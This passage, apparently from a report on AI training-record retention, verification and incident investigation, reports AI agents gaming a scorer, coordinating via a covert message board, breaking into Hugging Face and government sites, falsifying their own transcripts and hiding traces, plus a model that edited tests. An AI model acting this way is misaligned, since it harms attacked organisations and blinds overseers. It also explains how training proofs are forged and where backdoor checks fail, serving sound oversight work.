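Splitting the key reduces both risks. Software can split a key among five people so that any three can rebuild it. It picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each person one point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola, and therefore the key, but two points fit a parabola through any height on the axis, so two people together learn nothing about the key. If each person independently has a 5% chance of losing their share, the chance of losing the key is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single holder.

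Who holds the shares matters as much as the mathematics. If company staff hold three of the five, they can open the files without any outsider, and they can also make the files unreadable by destroying their shares. If outsiders hold three, they can do the same without the company. A developer and a regulator may reasonably disagree about which arrangement is worse.

An offline copy is a set of tapes or disks with no network connection. At 18 terabytes per tape, the 150 full states would fit on nine tapes. Network intruders, faulty scripts and models can't reach a tape in a safe, but someone could still physically steal it. Staff also have to connect a tape to check that it still works.

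In escrow, an independent organisation keeps a copy and releases it only under agreed conditions. This protects against losing records when a company fails or destroys them, whereas a failed proof of retention only reveals the loss and can't restore the file. The proposal for retired weights favours proofs because escrow creates another copy that could be stolen.

| Method | Best protection against | Main weakness | Time to open a file |
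|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with split keys | Theft by an intruder or one insider | Too many lost shares make the files useless | Hours, to gather the holders |
| Offline copy | Intruders, faulty scripts and models | Physical theft, and decay that nobody notices | Hours or days |
| Escrow | The developer's failure or dishonesty | Another site to defend | Days, depending on the agreement |

Developers can combine these methods by having the escrow organisation hold only encrypted files while other people hold the key shares. A break-in at the escrow organisation then doesn't expose the model.

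For the example run, it would be sensible to encrypt all checkpoints with split keys and put the second copy of the final weights in escrow. The full states saved before changes should also have an offline copy, because investigators are most likely to need those. Once software has removed any passwords and restricted access to the working attacks, the transcripts and change logs can stay on ordinary encrypted storage, where reviewers can search them.

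Encryption protects a checkpoint only until someone uses it. To run the model, the key holders must rebuild the key, and the weights are then unencrypted in the chips' memory. This should happen on machines without an internet connection, and the log should record who opened the file and why. The yearly test of a random checkpoint should start from the encrypted copy, so that the key holders find out before an investigation whether three of them can still produce their shares.

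## Checking that the records describe the run that took place

A record that nobody has altered can still be false. If the example team trained on code for cyberattacks from day 30 to day 50 but left that code out of the data list, every hash would still match.

A reviewer can test the list of training data by rerunning part of the training, because the same starting weights, data and settings lead to almost the same result. For example, the reviewer loads the full training state from the end of day 30, trains on the data listed for day 31, and compares the result with the state the team saved a day later. If the list leaves out a lot of data, the two states will differ by more than chance would explain.

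### Shavit's scheme

Rerunning part of a declared run can't reveal a run that the developer never mentioned. The scheme that Shavit proposed in 2023 therefore starts with the chips:

1. In a large run, each chip holds only part of the weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the work, copies that part to the developer's storage and computes its hash. It stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. If the developer could predict the moment, it could swap in innocent weights just beforehand.
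2. The developer stores the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints of its runs, and gives the inspectors hashes of them.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the logged hashes and look for signs of tampering. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and the records of the run they came from. The two sides then retrain a few short segments on a cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection, so the inspectors never see the raw data.
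4. An international body tracks who owns each chip, starting at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training.

The retrained weights won't match the chip's hash, because even a tiny difference in the weights changes the hash completely. The hash shows that the saved weights were on the chip, and retraining shows that the listed data could have produced them.

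Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to check each year for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. The calculation assumes H100 chips that each log their weights once every ten days on average.

| Size of run the rule covers (operations) | Owner of 1,000 chips | Owner of 100,000 chips | Owner of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
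| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (PaLM, a Google model) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they leave hashes on more chips or over a longer period. By the same formula, a threshold set at the example run's 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations would require about 1,200 inspections a year for an owner of 100,000 chips. The guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the threshold, since weights logged before a run crosses the threshold don't show a breach.

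Shavit assumes a worldwide total of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations. These assumptions would require 232,000 chip inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

These numbers assume that the most dangerous models still need large numbers of specialised chips, that the firmware works, and that anyone who disables it leaves physical marks an inspector can find. Many of the chips sold before 2023 lack the necessary security features. Chips used for other work, such as climate models, would be exempt until inspectors could reliably recognise training. The 2026 telemetry studies have made reliable recognition more plausible.

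The scheme also needs a test that reliably exposes false training records. Shavit didn't have one, and warned that "there may be a long way to go" before anyone had a test that was both efficient and hard to fool.

### Proof-of-learning and how people forged it

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced the retraining step in *Proof-of-Learning* to settle disputes over stolen models. A thief has the final weights but not the training history, so the real owners can prove they trained the model by producing that history. A proof-of-learning consists of checkpoints saved at regular intervals, a list of the data used at each step, hashes of that data, and the training settings.

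To check the proof, a reviewer reruns selected segments and accepts each one if the result is close enough to the saved checkpoint. The cost depends on how much the reviewer reruns in each epoch, or pass through the data:

share of training repeated = (segments per epoch × steps per segment) ÷ steps per epoch

The tests had 390 steps per epoch, so rerunning one step per epoch would repeat about 0.26% of the training, and rerunning one 39-step segment per epoch would repeat 10%.

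The segments have to be short. Jia and colleagues measured the gap between an honest rerun and the original on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. For a small image model, the gap was about 0.001 after a single step but about 0.96 after a full run. An honest developer who repeated the whole run would therefore end up with weights almost as far from the original as those of a separately trained model.

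A cheat could join the start of one run to the end of another, leaving a single false step in the middle. If the reviewer checked one random step per epoch, the chance of finding the join would be only 1 in 390. But the join changes the weights much more than any honest step does, so the paper's method reruns the steps with the largest changes. A cheat could also work backwards from the final weights, but the authors conjectured that this would take at least as much computation as training.

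All seven people who wrote the original proof-of-learning paper also helped write the most damaging critique of it, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). The critique produced forgeries with a fraction of the computation earlier ones needed, and concluded that nobody could build a provably robust check without a better theory of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still describes the method as vulnerable to false proofs that take little computation to produce.

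A developer trying to deceive a safety reviewer is a harder opponent than a model thief, because it knows the true history of the run and can build a false one around it. It may also be willing to spend more than the original run cost to avoid getting caught.

### Testing which data a model saw

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as a procedure that lets a developer convince a reviewer which data produced a set of weights. With high probability, the developer should pass only if it names the true data. The paper offers a set of practical tests but doesn't claim that they meet this definition.

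The most original test relies on a language model predicting text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, an advantage that then fades. The reviewer samples a little of the data listed for each segment and measures how well the neighbouring checkpoints predict it. If the records are accurate, the advantage jumps at the checkpoint right after that segment. If the developer invented a checkpoint by averaging two others, there is no such jump.

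Under the proposed method, the developer must also compute the random seed from hashes of the whole dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data, so changing one character in one document produces a completely different order. A dishonest developer therefore can't adjust a fake dataset bit by bit until it seems to lead to the real weights. The example team could have met the seed requirement even though it changed the data on day 12, by computing a new seed from the new dataset.

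Most of the experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Others applied the memory test to published checkpoints from Pythia models with up to one billion parameters, and the effect grew stronger with model size. The new tests cost 1.3% as much as the original training when the reviewer samples 1% of the data, which would be about $400,000 for the example run. Rerunning suspicious segments costs extra.

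| Deception | How the tests responded |
|---|---|
| Joining two runs | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the data listed before the join |
| Inventing intermediate checkpoints | The memory test failed |
| Claiming data the model never saw | The memory test could pick out even 5% missing from a segment |
| Training on extra, undeclared data | The memory test missed it, but rerunning the segment exposed it |

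Undeclared data is the deception that matters most to a safety reviewer, but the memory test can't detect it because the reviewer doesn't know what text to try. In the experiments, adding 5% of computer code to one segment made the weights move suspiciously far, and a rerun confirmed the problem. A careful cheat could also remove some declared data so that the weights moved a normal distance, but the memory test might then detect the missing data.

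Choi and colleagues say that the checks would still miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, the few documents that can be enough to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), and very small edits to the weights. The memory effect is also weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

### Why honest reruns differ

All these tests need a tolerance because rounding prevents a rerun from matching the original exactly, even when the records are accurate. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. Different types of chip divide up a calculation differently and so add numbers in different orders, and the resulting differences grow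 over thousands of steps.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed these differences in tests on three types of Nvidia chip, so the developer and the reviewer got identical weights. In their method, the developer calculates with extra digits and rounds after each stage. When a value lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the developer logs which way it was rounded, and the reviewer's software rounds it the same way.

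An honest rerun now matches exactly, so the reviewer doesn't have to allow a margin of error that a cheat could exploit. The reviewer can compare hashes instead of whole checkpoints, using a binary search to find where they first differ. With 90 daily hashes, that takes at most seven comparisons. A cheat could still choose some of the rounding directions, but the authors think this gives too little control to plant a chosen backdoor.

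The main drawback is that the reviewer repeats the entire run, which takes 1.3 to 1.7 times the normal training time. That would cost between $40 million and $50 million for the example run, and probably more, because AI chips get much of their speed from calculating with fewer digits. The largest model the authors tested was a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. They left training spread across many chips, such as the 2,048 in the example run, to future work.

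### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer publishes hash-like commitments to the data and the weights, then proves that a stated training procedure produced those weights from that data. The reviewer doesn't have to rerun the training, trust the developer or see the data. But the procedure becomes visible, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, and developers often treat it as a trade secret.

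To fake a proof, a developer would have to break the cryptography or find a flaw in the software. But it could still give a valid proof of how it trained one model and then release another, so the reviewer must also check that the released weights match the commitment.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit as having two stages. First, the developer proves how it trained the model. An auditor can then ask for the result of any calculation on the hidden data or weights, with a proof that the result is correct. For example, an auditor could ask how many documents contain a known piece of attack code.

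The obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. Early systems handled only simple statistical models, and *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. Kaizen, a 2024 system for neural networks, was tested on an image model with about 10 million parameters. Proving one training step took about 15 minutes according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), or 22 minutes according to Srivastava and colleagues. Even at 15 minutes each, proving the example run's 937,500 steps one after another would take nearly 27 years, and the example model is 7,000 times larger than the image model.

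Cryptographers also have to deal with rounding, because their proofs normally work with exact numbers. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) is an attempt to extend the theory to approximate numbers.

Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by proving much less. The developer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint predicts it. Because the auditor chooses last, the developer can't tune the model to the test. A proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, counting only the main operations, and the auditor could check it in less than half a second.

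A developer could in principle use such proofs to let a reviewer run the memory test on all 90 daily checkpoints without handing over any weights, because the test only requires measuring how well successive checkpoints predict a sample of text. The proofs do not directly prove anything about how the developer trained the model.

| Method | What it can show | Largest model tested | Cost to check |
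|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues) | Someone did the work of training | ResNet-50, about 23 million parameters | 0.26% of training or more, depending on segments |
| Proof of training data (Choi and colleagues) | The declared data shaped the weights | 1 billion parameters for the memory test, 124 million for the rest | 1.3% of training, plus reruns |
| Exact replay (Srivastava and colleagues) | Every step followed the stated procedure | 117 million parameters | 130–170% of training |
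| Proof of every step (Kaizen) | The same, without revealing the data | About 10 million parameters | 15–22 minutes per step to produce |
| Proof of a score (Liang and colleagues) | A fixed checkpoint gets a certain score | 13 billion parameters | About two minutes to produce |

### Rerunning three days of the example

The example team kept a full training state for each of the 90 days of pretraining. Suppose a reviewer picks three days at random and reruns them on the same type of chip:

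3 × 24 hours × 2,048 chips ≈ 147,000 chip-hours

At $6.90 per chip-hour, that is about $1 million, or 3.3% of the cost of the run. The reviewer should also rerun one of the days a second time to measure how far two honest reruns differ, which adds about $340,000. A reviewer with only 256 chips would need eight days to rerun each day of training. Spreading the work over fewer chips would also change the order of the additions, so the tolerance might have to be wider.

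The chance of catching a deception depends on how many of the 90 days it affected. The table assumes that rerunning an affected day exposes undeclared data if it made up at least 5% of that day's training data, as in the GPT-2 experiments.

| Deception | Chance that three random days expose it |
|---|---|
| Undeclared attack code on all 90 days | Almost certain |
| Undeclared attack code from day 30 to day 50 | 55% |
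| Undeclared attack code on one day | 3.3% |
| Two runs joined together | 3.3%, but comparing all the daily checkpoints should reveal the jump |
| A few documents that plant a backdoor | Very low, even if the reviewer picks the right day |
| A second, secret run on other chips | None |

A reviewer can improve these odds without rerunning more days. The memory test and a plot of how far the weights moved each day cover the whole run, and the reviewer can use them to choose which days to rerun. At least one day should still be chosen at random, so that a cheat can't plan around the choice. Day 12 is also worth including, because the team says it changed the data then.

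Shorter segments help even more. With the compute needed to rerun three days, the reviewer could rerun 72 separate hours instead. If the team had trained on undeclared data for one full day, the chance that at least one of those hours fell within it would be about 56%, compared with 3.3% for rerunning three whole days. Rounding differences also have less time to build up in an hour.

The retention schedule deletes hourly states after seven days, so the reviewer would have to choose which hours to check while training was still under way. Each week, an outside party could draw five or six hours at random, and the team would archive the states at the start and end of each. The team should publish hashes of the hourly states before it learns which hours were drawn.

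Choi and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, another way to save the reviewer money. The developer reruns the full chosen day on its own chips, at its own expense, and saves, for example, 100 checkpoints. The reviewer then reruns only the stretch between two consecutive checkpoints, which takes about 14 minutes on 2,048 chips and costs roughly $3,400.

### Reinforcement learning with live tools

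The 20 days of reinforcement learning, which produced the test-editing habit, are much harder to check. The model generates the data during training, so the team can't publish a hash of it in advance. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend his approach to this case, and Choi and colleagues state that their protocol doesn't apply to it.

Small differences also matter more. A model writes by choosing each token at random from a list of likely ones. A tiny rounding difference can occasionally change that choice, and everything the model writes afterwards may then change. If rounding changed one choice in every 100,000 tokens, about 39% of the example's 50,000-token episodes would differ in a rerun. A different episode can get a different score, which changes the next weight update.

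Live tools make an exact rerun impossible because websites change. Even if every tool gave the same answers, a slow reply could delay an episode and move its score into a later update.

The team's saved records still allow a partial check if the reviewer tests each step separately. Once an episode is over, its transcript and score are fixed data, so the reviewer can rerun the update that followed, just as in pretraining. The reviewer can also run the archived grader on its saved inputs to see whether it gives the same scores. Finally, the reviewer can load the checkpoint that supposedly wrote a transcript and calculate how likely it was to produce those words. A fabricated transcript, or one from another model, would probably contain many words the checkpoint was unlikely to produce.

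These checks can't show whether a website returned the text in the transcript, so the reviewer has to compare the transcript with network logs. They also can't reveal episodes that the team left out of the archive and never used in an update. Hashes that the collector recorded during the run are better evidence that the archive is complete.

### Is it ready to use?

The simpler checks could start now because they need few changes to normal practice. Developers already save checkpoints. Choi and colleagues ask them to fix the data order and the starting seed, and to record the other seeds. Shavit suggests that companies could already publish hashes of their training records and help one another test them, and that governments could build neutral clusters and practise inspecting chips. He also argues that imperfect tests can deter cheating, because the developer has to commit to its records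 before it knows which tests the reviewer will use, and reviewers can keep some of their methods secret.

Sceptics can point to weaknesses in the same papers. Choi and colleagues call their tests an "opening proposal", and the forgeries of proof-of-learning show that such proposals can fail quickly. Choi and colleagues also ran their rerun experiments on only a few chips, with a model more than 500 times smaller than the example model. A reviewer also needs access to a large cluster and to the developer's code and data, which few companies would hand over voluntarily.

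The sceptics are right that no regulator should clear a company, or accuse one of lying, based on a rerun alone. A rerun can fail for innocent reasons, such as a code edit that an engineer never saved, and it can succeed despite a small deception.

Reruns can already serve the more modest purpose of finding gaps in an archive. If the example team can't reproduce a day of its own training run, its archive lacks something that an investigator would need, whether or not anyone lied. An operator that grants a large reservation could require a hash of the data list before training starts, fixed seeds, and a rerun of one randomly chosen hour each week. Over 13 weeks, the reruns would cost about $180,000, or 0.6% of the run's cost.

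## Giving investigators access after an incident

Even a good archive is useless to investigators who can't access it. After an incident, the company whose model misbehaved usually decides who gets access, what they may read and how much they may publish. OpenAI made those decisions in the summer of 2026, when it let three outside researchers study how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Their study is the fullest test of this kind of access so far, and in it they describe in detail how they worked and what they couldn't find out.

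### Six steps to have ready

A developer should write its procedure before the first incident, because it won't have time to design one afterwards.

1. Stop deletion, as the example developer did when it received the letter about the break-in of 9 June.
2. Copy volatile data, meaning anything that will soon change or disappear by itself. This includes the contents of running agents' environments, caches and recent network logs. If agents used an outside website, the developer should ask its owner the same day to preserve the records.
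3. List what exists and what is missing. For each kind of record, the list gives the number of files, the dates they cover and any known gaps. The example team's list would include the hourly training states it lost before it stopped the script.
4. Agree scope and terms with the investigators, including who chooses the data and what the developer may remove from their report.
5. Give access to the records, the staff and, if possible, the model.
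6. Publish the findings, mark each redaction, and state whether any conclusion depends on it.

It is safer to agree on the questions an investigation should answer, and let investigators look back as far as they need to, than to limit it to set dates. If the example developer limited the investigation to 9 June, the investigators would not see that the team had switched to a new grader two days earlier.

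The terms should also cover computing time. The example run's reinforcement learning produces about 500 billion tokens of transcripts, so investigators would need an AI model to search them. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI at first let its investigators process 40 million tokens a minute and later raised the limit to 400 million. One pass through the example's transcripts would take almost nine days at the first rate and 21 hours at the second.

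### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident began during a set of security tests called ExploitGym. Each task requires an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw. By one estimate, 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be completed that way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared a service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used its storage as a message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

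About 95% of the attacking agents ran on one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI's summary of the report adds that the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

The dates below come from Wijk and colleagues and from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

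| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training are already using unauthorised message boards |
| 8 July | Agents set up the main board |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alarm |
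| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible, and copies the message board |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 29 July | OpenAI and the outside investigators agree on seven questions |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports |

OpenAI promptly copied the board on the day it found the evidence. But the attack had ended a week earlier, and during that week agents had been breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

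### Six days on site

Two of the investigators, Wijk and Cotra, worked for METR, and the third, Greenblatt, worked for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days at its offices. They started with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries, and asked for more. OpenAI added about 200 transcripts, and late on the last day it supplied about 1.2 million board entries. The investigators warned in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

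OpenAI invited the investigators back for two days on 5 August and two more on 15 August. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The 1.2 million entries came from a store of about 20 million files and directories. Agents had put "zz" at the start of their messages, so the investigators could pick them out. Most of the entries were fragments of larger files, and the investigators reassembled or identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. With help from an OpenAI researcher, they also examined the other 18.8 million entries, which didn't look like deliberate communication.

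OpenAI had chosen the investigators' 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To check whether they had the right ones, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. After the second visit, this test suggested that the transcripts contained only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the test and estimated the share at roughly 30%.

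For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and supplied every transcript it found that mentioned the message board's address. The investigators then traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and linked another six to an agent in the supplied transcripts. They estimate that the agents in those transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. That is slightly too confident, because a sample of 100 would also be consistent with a share of about 95%, but the set of transcripts was clearly close to complete.

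The investigators didn't discover until their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report based on the two days OpenAI first offered would have left this out.

The analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of AI computing, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided it free, but a university team or a regulator might have to pay for it. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the analysis. Its safety filters interfered with the work at first, so OpenAI had to supply a version without them.

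This model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that contained errors. For example, it left out a large part of the data for a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule out that it had. Having another company's model check a sample would have reduced the risk, though OpenAI would have had to let a rival's model read its transcripts.

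### What would have closed the gaps

| Gap | What remained uncertain | Choice that would have closed it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts gave only approximate start and end times | The exact order of events | Record the time of every action as it happens |
| Resets of the agents' containers (isolated software environments) erased recent steps | What agents did in 3–4% of their activity | Send each step to an archive outside the container immediately |
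| Training was out of scope | How the models learned this behaviour | Keep transcripts and checkpoints from May onwards, and include training in the scope |
| OpenAI had encrypted the main model and closed it to research | Whether it would have acted differently in a slightly different situation | Let key holders open it for agreed tests on an isolated machine |
| OpenAI copied the message board after agents had gained control of the system that held it | Whether agents had altered or deleted messages | Copy shared services to a separate archive every night |
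| Agents also exchanged files through outside services | What else they shared | Keep network logs, and ask those services to preserve their records |

Of the missing records, action times would have been the cheapest to keep. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing available. It did retrieve 20 exact times, which the investigators used to check their own estimates. If each of the example run's 10 million episodes has 100 actions and each time takes eight bytes, the full set fills 8 gigabytes and costs about $2 a year to store.

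The encrypted model is a harder case, because OpenAI had a good reason to encrypt it. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use the model either, so nobody could remove the impossible task and see whether the model still attacked. A machine for such tests should not be connected to any other services, including internal ones like the one the agents used in July.

Training is the excluded subject that matters most for preventing another incident. METR's July list of questions for investigators included how such behaviour originates, but the agreement with OpenAI left this out. Better retention alone would not have solved this problem, because OpenAI could have kept all its training transcripts since May and still excluded them from the investigation.

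In other cases, no agreement could help because the record never existed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's report, describes an agent that deleted jobs at the company. People found out only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

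### How independent was the study?

A Mother Jones headline summed up the critics' view that OpenAI's "independent assessment" didn't look independent at all. The Indian Express wrote that OpenAI had tightly restricted the watchdogs.

Critics can find plenty of support in the study itself. OpenAI set the dates and asked for one of the seven questions: whether the design of the tests had contributed to the behaviour. The question is fair, but it could shift some of the blame away from the company's models. The agreement excluded the questions of whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its response was good enough.

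OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report except the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. It commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some emphasis and tone in response.

Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

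They nevertheless stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the free computing, and they say OpenAI redacted nothing important to those conclusions except where they note it in the report. They were grateful that OpenAI involved them while its own investigation was still under way, and they think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent".

The critics are right about the scope. The report doesn't establish whether OpenAI was careless, because nobody had permission to investigate that. The critics' case against the findings is much weaker. The report is unflattering to OpenAI, since it describes 700 of the company's agents attacking another company and others faking their own records. The investigators also pointed out the gaps in their data until OpenAI filled most of them.

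The argument about precedent depends on what other companies copy. OpenAI could have refused to let anyone in, so some access was better than none, but the next company can now offer investigators the same narrow access and call it standard practice.

Evidence from later reviews is mixed. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot in which METR and Redwood each placed one researcher inside OpenAI. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of a document Anthropic wrote about its own models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

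| Review | What the reviewers saw | The developer's power over publication | What readers learned about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face study (Wijk and colleagues) | Transcripts, board entries and staff | Could remove non-public information | Where the important ones were |
| Pilot at OpenAI (The Straits Times) | Internal code, documents and some staff | Could remove sensitive information; public got only a broad summary of a 61-page report | Nothing, as the terms forbade it |
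| Anthropic's risk report (Jurkovic and colleagues) | One internal document | Could veto the whole review | There were none |
| Anthropic's research speed (METR) | Internal data and staff | Could remove non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the last case, METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The redactions may be justified, but they leave readers to take METR's word for its conclusions. A second reviewer with the same access could read the full version and state publicly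 whether the evidence supports those conclusions.

A developer could address much of the criticism, without revealing trade secrets, by agreeing on terms for access before an incident. It could let investigators choose the dates and transcripts, allow redactions only for a short list of reasons, and set a deadline for requesting them. The terms should always leave investigators free to state how many redactions were made and what each one concerns.

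### What other inquiries have found

OpenAI's own report covers some of what the outside investigators couldn't. It describes several signs that models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, and OpenAI missed or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune reports that the company admitted some early signals could have led to a faster response.

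This admission is believable because OpenAI had little to gain from inventing it. CrowdStrike, a security company, also checked the key findings, but OpenAI hired the company. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so their study isn't an endorsement of it.

OpenAI has also been reviewing its agents' past activity. According to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, the company told Reuters that it had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face" and promised to share a framework for reporting such behaviour soon. The quoted statement does not rule out smaller incidents.

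Outsiders revealed some of those incidents before OpenAI did. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki and used several other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters made it public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Even a long review won't settle how often OpenAI's agents misbehave if only the company can see it.

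Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, tested how much investigators can find with no access. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining public traces of OpenAI agents that had targeted Australian government sites and others between March and September. The agents seem to have had ordinary research tasks, such as finding health statistics. They reached test versions of some websites, but as far as the team knew, the data they got there was already public.

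The team couldn't rule out access to sensitive data. Some of the agents' methods had erased records on outside services or made them inaccessible. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government websites* counts 55 affected sites. It reports that Asymmetric Security could not establish whether the agents were hiding their tracks on purpose or working around the limits of a test, so the headline goes further than the evidence. OpenAI replied that most of the activity involved "routine research tasks".

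OpenAI may be able to settle the question if it has kept its agents' transcripts from as far back as March, because these could contain data that no longer exists on the outside services.

Anthropic agreed to a wider inquiry by METR in September, after its models broke into outside organisations' systems in four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. According to Anthropic, all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so METR may need that partner's records as well.

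METR does not appear to have published any findings from this inquiry by mid-November. Its 5 November report on the speed of Anthropic's research is separate, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes.

### Four ways to give access

| Method | Who controls the questions and data | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site reading | Usually the developer | Investigators read the original records | Access ends when they leave |
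| Queries run by the developer | Investigators write the queries, but the developer runs them | Can cover a whole archive and reveal few secrets | The developer could leave files out |
| Embedded evaluators | Both, under a standing agreement | They know the systems before an incident | They may grow too close to their hosts |
| Statutory investigator | The investigator | Can compel the developer to cooperate | Needs a law, staff and time |

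Wijk and colleagues used the first method and partly relied on the second. They finished writing away from OpenAI's offices and could no longer look things up, so several details remained unconfirmed. In one footnote, for example, they admit they had lost track of which agent had produced a piece of reasoning.

An investigator can test whether a developer is running queries honestly. If the victim's logs show 40 connections from the developer's agents, a search of the transcripts should find all 40. The number of files searched should also match the number in the developer's tamper-evident log. These checks won't catch every omission, but they make a careless or selective search much easier to spot.

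Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months. In the OpenAI pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A permanent evaluator could have checked the fixes by testing the system again.

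Air accident investigation is one model for giving investigators legal powers. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board decides the scope of its investigations, can compel companies to hand over evidence, and is independent of the agency that regulates airlines. Airlines and manufacturers supply technical experts, but the Board writes the report. Lawyers can't use that report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information. The Board also keeps some material private. For example, it may publish a transcript of a cockpit recording, but not the recording itself.

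The US has no equivalent for AI. State attorneys general can demand records, but a company that expects them to sue has good reason to volunteer little. An AI board would also need records to examine. Aviation rules require airliners to carry flight recorders, but none of the main AI laws requires developers to keep training transcripts or checkpoints. Air investigations often take a year or more, and in that time an AI developer may replace its model several times.

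For serious incidents, a statutory investigator would still be the best of the four, because the company under investigation couldn't narrow the scope or end the visit. Until a law creates one, embedded evaluators with the right to read incident records seem the most useful substitute. They could start on the first day, whereas Wijk and colleagues didn't reach their agreement with OpenAI until nine days after the company had found the evidence.

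### Keeping the developer's secrets

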